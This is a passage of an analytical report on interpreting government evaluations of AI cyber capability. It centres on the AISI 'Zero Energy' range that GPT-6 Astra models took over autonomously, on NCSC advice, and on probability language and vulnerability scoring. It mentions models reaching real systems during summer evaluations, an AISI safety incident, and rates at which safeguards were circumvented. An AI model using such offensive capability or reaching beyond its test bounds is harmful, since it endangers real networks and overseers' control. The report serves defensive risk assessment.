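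The last two points help explain an apparent conflict with Irregular, which saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. AISI said its result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which refers to hardened targets. But a range with a major Windows protection turned off and updates at least two months old is not hardened in Irregular's sense. A buyer who reads "hardened" in a report has to check which protections were on.

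**Size and cloud services.** Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on to check logins and run security tools. These differences could make it easier or harder to attack than a real company's network. It has fewer places to search, but it also has fewer ways in, no employees to deceive and no old, forgotten servers, which often help intruders in real companies. A firm whose staff log in through a cloud provider can learn little from the test about that part of its defences.

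The models only had to recover one hash. They did not have to find valuable files, copy them out unnoticed or keep their access for weeks, so the test does not show that they could complete a theft or a ransomware attack. But control of the main administrator account usually gives an intruder the means to do both, so the steps the test left out account for more of the victim's loss than of the attack's difficulty.

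### The router error

AISI meant the models to start outside the company's network, break into an outward-facing machine, and use it to reach the protected systems behind it. But AISI had misconfigured the range's router, so it let through traffic with a forged address that made it seem to come from inside the network. This meant a model could contact internal services and the servers that check logins without first breaking into anything.

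The models still had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold, so AISI treats the test as one of assumed compromise, the same starting position as in The Last Ones. The chance that a complete attack from outside succeeds is the chance of getting in multiplied by the chance of then taking over the network. Zero Energy provides evidence only about the second. If a model could get in on one attempt in five, the whole attack would succeed at most one time in five.

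The error makes the result weaker than AISI intended, by an unknown amount. The result is still relevant, since intruders commonly start with a stolen password or a deceived employee. The error is also fairly realistic. Specialists built this network and the NCSC helped review its architecture, yet it went into use with a fault that undermined the barrier between outside and inside, so an ordinary company that has never tested its own barriers has less reason to trust them.

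The next version of the range will have two separate tests, one starting outside the network and one starting with a foothold. That should show how much of the models' success depended on the error.

### What the NCSC concluded

The NCSC's response was Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its central judgement. The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models can compromise a proportion of the country's company networks, particularly those that do not meet Cyber Essentials or its Cyber Assessment Framework. It also warned readers not to treat the result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation".

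The NCSC knows far more about British networks than anyone could learn from one range. Its statements draw on both that wider knowledge and the range results, without always separating the two.

| NCSC statement | What the test contributes | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The result is a significant step up in capability | Both Astra models solved the range and GPT-5.6 Sol did not | Results on earlier ranges |
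| The latest models could perhaps compromise a proportion of UK networks | They can take over a fairly well-protected network from inside | How weak real networks are and how attackers get in |
| Such attacks would probably be detectable | Almost nothing, since nobody was watching | Experience of how attack tools behave on live networks |
| Open models will probably have comparable ability during 2027 | The level that open models have to reach | AISI's measurements of the gap between open and closed models |
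| Reduce exposure to the internet and patch within hours | Very little, since the attack in effect began inside | Records of real break-ins |

The central judgement is sound only when the two kinds of evidence are combined. If a model can take over a network with good controls, it can presumably take over many with worse ones. To conclude anything about Britain, the NCSC also had to know that many British networks have worse controls, and it had been arguing this for some time. Martin reports that Richard Horne, its head, warned in November of vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

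Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as exposed credentials. These episodes are separate evidence on how a model might get in, which AISI could not test because of the router error, and they support the NCSC's judgement on that point.

"A proportion" is still too vague for a ministry to use in estimating national losses, because it could mean 2% of networks or 60%. It is more useful to an individual firm, because the NCSC named the kind of network it had in mind. A firm that does not meet Cyber Essentials should assume that the models could break into its network. A firm that does meet the standard cannot assume that it is safe from them, since Zero Energy followed many recommended practices and the models took it over anyway.

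### The advice and its fit with the test

The NCSC set three priorities. First, organisations should reduce what they expose to the internet, patch what remains "within hours (rather than days)" and monitor it continuously. Second, they should replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that they can no longer scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that an intruder may already be in them. Third, for the rest of the network, the NCSC recommends passkeys, tested backups and incident rehearsals.

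The NCSC's decision to put internet-facing systems first is sensible. Real attacks, including those of the autumn, support starting there, and disconnecting a server that nobody needs is cheaper than monitoring it at night. The order does not come from the Zero Energy test, where a router error allowed the models to bypass those systems. A firm that based its priorities on the test alone would start with the third item, particularly the administrator accounts that an intruder wants once inside.

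Zero Energy gives the least support to the demand for patching within hours. Updates fix known flaws, but AISI reports that the models devised their own techniques. AISI would have to repeat the test with current updates installed to learn how much patching helps against such an attacker. As with the financial supervisors' advice in May, firms also have to weigh the risk that an untested update stops an important system.

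The statement about old risk assessments is better founded. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed even The Last Ones, so an analysis from 2025 will usually treat a long attack on a whole network as work for skilled people. The estimates that need revision are the chance that an intruder with a foothold takes over the network, how long this takes and how many people could afford it. The firm's estimate of what a week without its systems would cost does not depend on AI and may still be valid.

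A risk that a board accepted in 2025 could also be too high to accept now. Suppose a company estimated a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack through an old server, with a loss of £500,000. It kept the server because a replacement would have cost £8,000 a year, more than the expected loss of £5,000. The replacement becomes worthwhile once the chance exceeds 1.6%. Neither AISI nor the NCSC can tell the company the new chance, but its security staff can probably judge whether it is above 1.6%.

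The NCSC's date for open models is "during 2027", and firms should plan for the early part of that year. The estimate rests on the gap between closed and open models, which KBY Technologies gives as four to six months. GPT-6 Astra, which also solved Zero Energy every time, came out in early September 2026, and four to six months later is January to March 2027. The gap is an average and might be longer for difficult ranges, but Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones just over three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so. Firms have little notice partly because AISI published the Zero Energy result three months after OpenAI had begun releasing one of the models tested.

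### How the press told it

Journalists reported the limits of this test better than they had the April test's. Zorz, Constantin, Thesis9 and KBY Technologies all told readers about the disabled safeguards and the router error, though the headlines were worded less carefully.

Constantin and Shanklin (2026) both put the fastest of the twelve runs in the headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Constantin gives the medians in the article, but many people will remember only the five-hour figure.

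A security team planning how quickly it must respond should consider both the model's usual time and the fastest run, which was much shorter at five hours and 18 minutes. An attacker can deliberately try for a fast run by using many copies of the model at once. GPT-6.2 Astra costs roughly $10 an hour to run, so twelve copies working for that long would cost about $600, and one of them might well finish. However, twelve intruders on a single live network would also create more detectable activity and could interfere with one another.

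Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) went further. Its title means "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it." ChatGPT is the public product, but AISI had removed its safeguards for the test, and readers could easily take "British security" to mean real British systems. The title also contrasts the time to build the range with the time to solve it. Thesis9 points out that this does not compare human attackers with AI ones, because that would require people to attack the same network.

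EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) described twelve runs of one test as twelve tests. Succeeding in all twelve runs shows that the model is consistent on that network, but succeeding on twelve different networks would be much stronger evidence that it could attack a new one.

The NCSC's caution was also missing in places. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* correctly reports that older risk analyses are "now likely out of date", but its browser title drops "likely". fromIT sells Cyber Essentials certification and incident response, so it benefits when readers feel urgency. The NCSC itself introduced its post by saying that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", a broader claim than its judgement about a proportion of networks.

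*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) may be the most accurate of the short headlines, because it makes a claim only about the test and not about any company. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote much the same on X: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### What remains of April's reassurance

Some readers took comfort from AISI's caveats in April, reasoning that their own networks had better controls than The Last Ones, or that no one had left a route through those networks for a model to find. The Australian Signals Directorate took comfort from the industrial range until a newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in May, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported.

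The Zero Energy test has removed most of the remaining reasons for firms to discount such results. Zero Energy's controls were better than those of many real companies, and nobody had planted an attack route. A firm can still point to the missing Windows protection and the older updates, but relying on those details would be unwise because the models succeeded in all 23 completed runs.

AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the results do not give a rate of progress. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations after a safety incident in the summer. Differences between results before and after those changes may therefore come partly from the test conditions. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested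 on the same range, is more reliable than any comparison with the April results.

Two of the caveats from April still apply. AISI has not shown that a model can get into a protected network from outside, or that it can take one over while a competent team is trying to stop it. Now, as in April, a bank with round-the-clock monitoring would be right to think that the test did not cover its situation, but wrong to conclude that the attack would fail.

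## What a usable evaluation report contains

A firm that wanted to understand the Zero Energy result in December had at least four documents to read. AISI published a short post and a technical report, the NCSC published a post with its advice, and OpenAI had described GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in a system card two weeks earlier. These organisations write for different readers, and a non-specialist can misread each kind of document in a different way.

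### Four formats and their uses

A short post from an institute suits a reader who wants to know whether anything important has changed. AISI ended its April post on Mythos Preview with basic security advice, which journalists could report alongside the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* put the advice in its headline and explained that the test had no active defenders. But many people read only the beginning of a post, and the first three paragraphs of AISI's December post give the result and mention the disabled safeguards, but not the router error or the lack of defenders.

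A long technical report lets specialists check the work. Constantin had to read AISI's technical report to learn who built the range and who reviewed its design. A manager can rarely decide anything from such a report alone, but can give it to a security team with a precise question, such as which Windows protections were on. A reader may also pick out one setting and misjudge what it means, as the BIS staff did with AISI's token limit.

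A reading guide would help readers find the sections they need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a long assessment of twelve companies' safety policies, begins by listing the sections to read for a summary, for the main results or for one company. An evaluator could organise the guide by decision, with one list of sections for people who set patching deadlines and another for people who buy AI models.

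A laboratory's system card is most useful to a customer choosing a model or a level of access. According to Thesis9, OpenAI's card of 17 November rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, so the lower price of Sol does not mean that it falls below the threshold.

However, ratings are hard to compare between laboratories. In January, Jackson and colleagues compared the companies' definitions. Amazon's "Critical" rating covers a model that helps a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. OpenAI's requires the model to do far more on its own, against hardened targets. The same model could therefore be Critical under Amazon's policy but only High under OpenAI's. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had not specified any cyber thresholds, so a buyer could learn nothing from the lack of a Critical rating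 from one of them.

System cards also contain percentages that sound more reassuring than they should. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because some tricks fail every time, but a customer should still ask how many attempts an attacker can make before OpenAI closes the account.

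An intelligence assessment gives the longest-range forecast. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers the period to 2028 and combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. It can therefore take account of real attackers' intentions, which no cyber range measures. This makes it a better basis than a test result for a ministry's multi-year budget, though outsiders cannot check the classified part.

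The NCSC's previous assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), shows how such a document can mislead as it ages. It called the development of fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 "unlikely", which on the NCSC's scale means a 25–35% chance. But in the next sentence it stated without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". A board that remembered only that sentence would have been certain of something the NCSC thought had roughly a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

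Zero Energy makes the 2025 estimate look too low, but it is not conclusive because the models started inside a network that nobody was defending. Even a real attack of this kind would not prove that the analysts had reasoned badly, since about three in ten events given a 30% chance should happen.

### The British probability scale

UK intelligence analysts express probability in fixed terms from a scale called the Probability Yardstick. The scale comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for the government's analysts. The official guide, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment*, divides it into seven approximate ranges.

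| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The guide warns against words such as "might", which hint at a judgement without making it clear. Irregular's conclusion that attackers' use of GPT-6 Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems" has this weakness, because it would be true whether the chance of serious harm was 2% or 90%.

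The phrase "possible – perhaps likely", from the NCSC's December statement about UK company networks, is also hard to place on the Yardstick. If "possible" means "realistic possibility", the statement covers everything from 40% to 75%. If it has its everyday meaning, the lower end could be close to zero. The statement appeared in a blog post, so readers cannot tell whether the Yardstick applied. *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* asks intelligence analysts to explain any probability language that does not come from the Yardstick. The NCSC could have done this with a few words in brackets.

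Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement separately from its probability, as *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. They could call an attack "likely" based on twenty similar incidents or on one informant's report. The probability is the same in both cases, but new information could easily change the second estimate. A board with a low-confidence estimate should therefore prefer measures it can reverse. The NCSC gave no confidence ratings in its May 2025 assessment, so its readers could not apply this rule.

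Many organisations use the same words differently in their own risk registers. In the NHS Counter Fraud Authority's matrix, a "likely" event happens at least monthly and an "unlikely" one at least annually. An event that happens at random once a year on average has an 86% chance (1 − e⁻²) of happening at least once in two years, which is "highly likely" on the Yardstick but "unlikely" in the matrix. If a hospital manager copied "likely" from an NCSC assessment of the next two years into such a matrix, the entry would mean about 24 attacks instead of one probable attack.

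An attack is also less likely to hit a particular organisation than to happen somewhere in the country. Martin reported that the NCSC's 2026 annual review called it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure would use AI-powered malware by 2028. If 500 operators are equally exposed, and there is an 85% chance of one such attack and no chance of more, each operator has a 0.17% chance of being hit. That chance would be higher if criminals attacked several operators, but an operator still could not use 85% to calculate its own expected loss.

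### How readers understand probability words

The problem arose as early as 1951, when US intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) examines how people in 24 countries understood probability words in sentences from climate reports. Readers generally took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the scientists had intended, and adding numerical ranges brought them closer to the intended meaning.

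The position of the numbers also matters. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the US intelligence scale. Some participants saw the range in brackets after each term, others could open a table of ranges or hover over a term to see its range, and a control group saw no numbers. Answers matched the official scale 66% of the time with brackets and 32% without numbers. The table and the hover text made no substantial difference.

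The NCSC printed the Yardstick near the start of its May 2025 assessment and then expressed likelihoods only in words. Its readers could see the ranges without clicking on anything, so they may have understood the words better than the participants who had to open a table. Still, adding the range each time, as in "highly likely (80–90%)", would be an easy improvement.

It might also have helped with the headlines about the annual review. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) had "likely" in its headline instead of "highly likely", which on the Yardstick lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) left the uncertainty out of its headline and put "likely" in the summary. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) gave "highly likely"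 correctly in its fifth paragraph, but not in its headline. The NCSC's own press release was headed "UK facing AI-powered attacks". Most of these headlines also referred to AI attacks in general instead of ransomware, and a broader event can have a higher probability.

Readers comparing two official judgements have to check that they concern the same event. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an earlier NCSC judgement that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. The NCSC's "highly likely" judgement in November was about ransomware on critical infrastructure, so it does not mean that the NCSC had become more worried about attacks on old technology.

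The participants in these experiments were not officials or managers reading AI evaluations. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* considers whether decision-makers in national security need more guidance or training to act on intelligence that analysts produce with AI, but reading that intelligence is a different task from reading a test of what AI can do. The case for any particular report format is therefore indirect, and rests on experiments with other readers and on the misreadings of 2026.

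A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could show two groups of managers the same result in different formats, ask what they would change, and compare their answers with specialists' answers. With about 93 managers in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of sound answers.

### What existing standards require

The most detailed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests comes from chemistry and biology. The first version of *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria in six categories. The categories cover the test's relevance to a real threat, how the evaluators built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how well the model did, how well people do on the same test, and how the evaluators interpret the results. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to judge a published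 report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the criteria to three laboratories' reports from spring 2025, which came out before the standard.

Much of this would also apply to cyber tests. For example, STREAM covers which version of the model the evaluators tested and how it relates to the released one. If AISI had reported this in April, readers might have known that Anthropic's partners had a stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had tested. A cyber range is a single simulated network rather than a set of questions, so a report on one should also give the attacker's starting access, the protections in place and who, if anyone, was defending.

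The US standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, published draft guidance in January 2026 on choosing automated benchmarks, running the tests and reporting the results. Like STREAM, the guidance mainly helps people produce or check a sound test. A firm could read a report that met every criterion and still not know whether the result applied to its own network.

European rules come closer to what such a firm needs. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions those reasons would no longer hold. A hospital or bank would find those conditions useful, but the report goes to the regulator, so they will see them only if the developer publishes a version that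 includes them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own policy. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. They scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that these criteria are demanding for a young industry. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company can therefore follow its policy exactly and still leave readers unsure how much risk remains.

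A report can describe a network's defences in precise terms. Meta's policy, as quoted by Jackson and colleagues, gives "fully patched, MFA-protected" as examples of what it means for a company network to be well protected. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity at login. Readers can disagree about whether Zero Energy was "hardened", but it fell short of Meta's description at least on patching.

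### A one-page summary of Zero Energy

Evaluators could put the most important entries from these standards on one page, and add the entries a firm needs to decide whether the result is relevant to it. The table shows how this might look for Zero Energy. The last column shows whether each entry is something AISI observed or arranged, or something somebody has to judge.

| Entry | Zero Energy | Basis |
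|---|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small, fairly well-protected Windows network from inside, without human help. | Test |
| Conditions | Safeguards off. No login details, internet access or planted route. Some Windows protections off, and no security updates from September 2026 or later. | Test |
| Not tested | Breaking in from outside, evading a security team, stealing data, attacking cloud services. | Test |
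| Uncertainty | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is probably at least 76%. Its success rate on other networks is unknown. | Test |
| Who can obtain the model | Customers get a version with safeguards, and approved security users get a more permissive one. Comparable open models will probably appear during 2027. | OpenAI's release terms; NCSC judgement |
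| Which organisations it applies to | Those that manage staff accounts with Active Directory on their own servers, especially if nobody can respond to an intruder at night. | Judgement |
| Expiry date | 4 January 2027 | Judgement |
| What would change the conclusion | More serious: an open model solves the range, or a model gets in from outside. Less serious: defenders stop the models, or the models fail against current updates and full Windows protections. | Judgement |

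The last column follows a rule in *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* that analysts should separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. The entry about which organisations the result applies to depends on the assumption that a real network with the same features would behave like the simulated one. If that assumption is wrong, the claim about the test is still true but is no longer relevant to the firm.

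The summary includes the effect of the router error, that the models in practice started inside the network, without naming the error. A manager needs to know the starting point, and the security team can find the cause in the technical report.

The expiry date depends on how soon attackers could get a comparable model they can run themselves. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models now trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten. The expiry date in the table is four months after GPT-6 Astra's release in early September, because checking too soon takes a few minutes, while checking too late could leave a firm relying on a restriction that no longer protects it. If no open model has solved the range by then, the evaluators can postpone the date by a month.

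The last entry includes results that would make the threat look smaller, not just larger, so that readers can tell from the page when to stop an expensive emergency measure.

### What evaluators might object

Evaluators already have most of the entries when the test ends, and the NCSC could supply the one on affected organisations. Evaluators could reasonably complain about the extra work, given the short testing window that Ghanem described, but AISI had 18 days between the end of testing and publication for GPT-6.2 Astra.

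One page cannot hold all the qualifications of a long report, but other people will shorten the report anyway. In April, ministers, regulators and journalists wrote summaries of the Mythos Preview test, and several didn't mention that the test had no defenders. A one-page summary by the evaluators would at least include the limits they consider most important, and anyone who needed more could still read the full report.

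Evaluators depend on developers for access, and developers may want to keep some details secret. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, several developers already share many details of their tests privately with outside bodies such as national AI institutes, so the remaining disagreement is about what the public may see. Little in the table should be sensitive. An evaluator can identify the version with just a label or a date of receipt, neither of which reveals how the model works. In December, AISI disclosed that it had tested a pre-release version and when it had done so.

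Publishing too much could also help attackers. A description of how the models took over Zero Energy might be useful to a criminal, so AISI has good reason to be careful with it. The summary can leave out the techniques, because a firm does not need them to decide whether to staff its security team at night. It also leaves out the price of a run, which matters more to somebody planning an attack than to most defenders.

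Evaluators have a stronger case when they point out that they do not know their readers' systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warned in June that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real ones. A summary cannot establish whether an attack would succeed at a particular bank, but it can describe the features that affected the test result so that the bank can compare them with its own network.

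The UK government already divides the work this way for its National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious risks to the country. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that officials estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack by weighing attackers' intent against their capability and the targets' vulnerability. A cyber evaluation informs the estimate of capability, intelligence agencies know most about intent, and each organisation has to assess its own vulnerability. A small firm without security staff could start by asking its IT supplier who responds to security alerts overnight and which Windows protections are switched on.

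## From a report to a decision: a procedure and three worked examples

Ministers, central-bank staff and journalists made a few recurring mistakes when reading the 2026 evaluations. The table lists four, each with a question that would have caught it.

| Mistake | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the test's conditions | The UK ministers' letter did not mention that the network Mythos Preview attacked had no defenders | Which of the test's conditions also hold here? |
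| Treating an attempt as a success | Staff of the Bank for International Settlements gave the price of one attempt as the price of a complete attack | How many attempts succeeded? |
| Reading a failure as safety | The Australian Signals Directorate took a failure on an industrial range as evidence that existing controls work | Where did the model stop, and why? |
| Relying on an old result | A newer version of the model completed that range two weeks after the Australian update | Has anybody tested a newer model since? |

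Retelling can also reverse a test condition. Digital Today, a Korean news site that got the story from a blockchain outlet, reported that AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a range simulating "real network environments and defenses", but the range had no active defenders.

Failures are particularly hard to interpret. AISI warns that when a model stalls partway through a range, evaluators cannot tell from the record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain such a long task. A better scaffold might solve the second problem without any new hacking ability.

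These mistakes did limited harm in 2026 because most of the advice that came with them was worth following anyway. They mattered more when someone had to decide what to do first, how fast to act or how much to spend.

Those choices differ between readers. A ministry decides whom to warn and how strongly. It may have intelligence about attackers, but it cannot inspect most of the networks concerned. A regulator decides what to demand and whom to examine first, and it can require firms to answer questions. A firm decides which systems to fix, disconnect or watch. It can check its own network but usually knows little about who might attack it.

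### A procedure in six steps

1. Name the decision, who can make it and by when. No test can answer "should we worry about AI?", but one can help with "should we pay someone to watch our alerts at night from January?"
2. Find the exact claim in the evaluator's own publication, including the model's version, the number of successes and attempts, and the date of the test.
3. List the test conditions and mark each one "same here", "different here" or "don't know". A one-page summary from the evaluator would make this much quicker.
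4. Ask who can obtain the model, in what form and when.
5. Separate the actions worth taking whatever the score from those that depend on it.
6. Set a date or an event for review.

For every condition marked "different here", the reader should also note whether the difference makes an attack easier or harder. The "don't know" entries are a list of questions for the IT department or supplier.

The answer about access is partly a forecast. The four-to-seven-month gap AISI found between closed and open models came from comparisons with closed models released by February 2026. AISI cautions that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps of April. A firm should therefore use the gap to decide when to check again, rather than count on having that long.

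The organisation can sort the actions by asking whether it would still take each one if the model had failed the test. It should start now on any action it would take anyway, without further debate about the score. If no remaining action depends on the score, the procedure can end there.

### When a control is worth its cost

For an action that depends on the score, let C be its yearly cost, p₀ and p₁ the yearly probabilities of a serious breach without and with it, and L the loss from a breach. The organisation should act if

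C < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

Suppose a control costs £80,000 a year and a breach would cost £2 million (all figures in this section's examples are invented). Dividing the cost by the loss gives 4%, so the control pays for itself if it cuts the yearly probability of a breach by more than 4 percentage points. A firm that puts that probability at 3% should not buy the control, since even a perfect one could cut it by only 3 points.

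The evaluation can change the firm's estimate of p₀. If the control would stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it is worth its cost once p₀ is above 8%. The firm therefore only has to judge whether the new result raises its estimate above 8%, which doesn't require an exact probability. A small increase is enough if its earlier estimate was 7%, but an estimate of 2% would have to more than quadruple.

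A firm considering several controls should assess them one at a time. With p₀ at 10%, the first control that halves the risk saves five percentage points, worth £100,000. A second control that halves the remaining risk saves only 2.5 points, worth £50,000. If each control costs £80,000, only the first is worth buying.

The rule is based on average losses, so a firm that would go bankrupt after a £2 million loss may reasonably pay more than the rule allows. The firm may also leave losses that fall on its customers or other companies out of its calculation. A regulator should include them, which is one reason to require more protection than a firm would choose for itself.

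### A score that people already mistake for risk

Security teams have had a similar problem for years with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its Base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage an exploit does to the affected system. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, give the formulas. In version 3, for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component, the two parts are

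exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user action

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − c)(1 − i)(1 − a)),

where c, i and a stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each term is a fixed number for a category such as "high" or "low". The Base score is the sum of the two parts, rounded and capped at 10. If anyone can easily exploit a flaw over the network, without a login or a user's help, and gain full control, the parts are about 3.9 and 5.9 and the score is 9.8.

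The formulas for CVSS Base scores do not account for whether criminals are using the flaw or whether a particular firm has exposed the affected system. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that Base scores measure severity and that nobody should use them alone to assess risk. But *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) reported that some organisations treated them as measures of risk, and that CVSS had become the de facto standard for deciding which flaws to fix.

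The user has to supply the missing threat and local parts of the score, because the NVD, the US government's database of known flaws, does not. In an example from CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a flaw scores 9.3 at first, 8.7 once the user records that a firewall protects the system, and 7.7 with an intrusion prevention system as well. If the user enters nothing about the threat, version 4.0 scores the flaw as if attackers had a working exploit, although only 3–5% of flaws have a known one.

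In *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues proposed an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree in which the answers to a few questions lead to an action instead of a number. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* lists four questions for an organisation that has to install a fix, and each has a counterpart for someone reading an AI evaluation.

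| SSVC question | Possible answers | Counterpart for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No evidence; public demonstration; active exploitation | Are attackers using models with this ability? |
| How exposed is the system? | Small; controlled; open | Could an attacker reach the test's starting point here? |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | Yes; no | Did the model work without human help? |
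| What harm would follow? | Low to very high | What would a successful attack cost us? |

The outcome is one of four levels of urgency: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. "Defer" means leaving the flaw for now and perhaps fixing it within 90 days. Two organisations can reach different answers about the same flaw. In CERT/CC's example, a developer's product includes a flawed software library but never uses the flawed part. The developer can wait, but the library's maker wants the flaw fixed quickly.

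CISA has adapted the tree for US government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* advises organisations to keep the questions and their definitions fixed but tailor the decisions. A ministry and a firm could likewise ask the same questions about an AI evaluation and act differently on the answers.

### How well the scores guide repairs

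*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) compares CVSS with EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere within 30 days. It uses 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025, with scores reconstructed as of 30 days after each flaw's publication. The top 5% under each system contained 1,919 flaws. Over the next 180 days, 40 of the 38,368 flaws entered CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of those 40, and the top 5% by CVSS included 5. A random selection of the same size would have included about two.

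CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws have the same score. Of the 1,919 places on its list, 1,678 went to flaws tied at 9.8, which the researchers ranked by publication date. The most favourable way of breaking the ties would have raised the number of correct picks only to nine. For flaws from early 2026, the CVSS list included 4 of 11 and the EPSS list 3, too few to rank the systems. Even the better list for 2025 contained about 120 flaws for each one that later entered the catalogue, and 21 of the 40 that did were on neither list.

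Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) were more critical of EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. They found that fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had received an EPSS score of 50% or more before they were listed. But a low score can still be useful for ranking. One flaw in the later study had an EPSS score of 3.5% a week after publication, which put it in the top 5%. A firm that waits for a score above 50% before making a repair will miss most exploited flaws, so it should use EPSS to decide the order of repairs.

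Koscinski and colleagues also applied SSVC to 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 of which attackers were known to have exploited. SSVC put none of the 13 in its most urgent category if an organisation rated the harm from an attack "low", eight if it chose "medium" and all 13 if it chose "high". The researchers had used CISA's catalogue to answer SSVC's question about exploitation, so this does not show that SSVC can predict which flaws attackers will use. The main argument for SSVC is that it uses information CVSS Base scores leave out.

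Collecting that information takes work. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) notes that analysts have to classify each flaw by hand, which is difficult when an organisation has thousands. People also disagree about the answers. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users in which ratings differed between people, and even for the same person over time. Two people should therefore mark the test conditions separately and discuss any differences.

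Spring and colleagues called their decision trees an "informed hypothesis" and invited others to test them. The six steps above deserve the same caution. They would have caught the main mistakes of 2026, but that is to be expected because they were based on those mistakes.

### A ministry considering a warning

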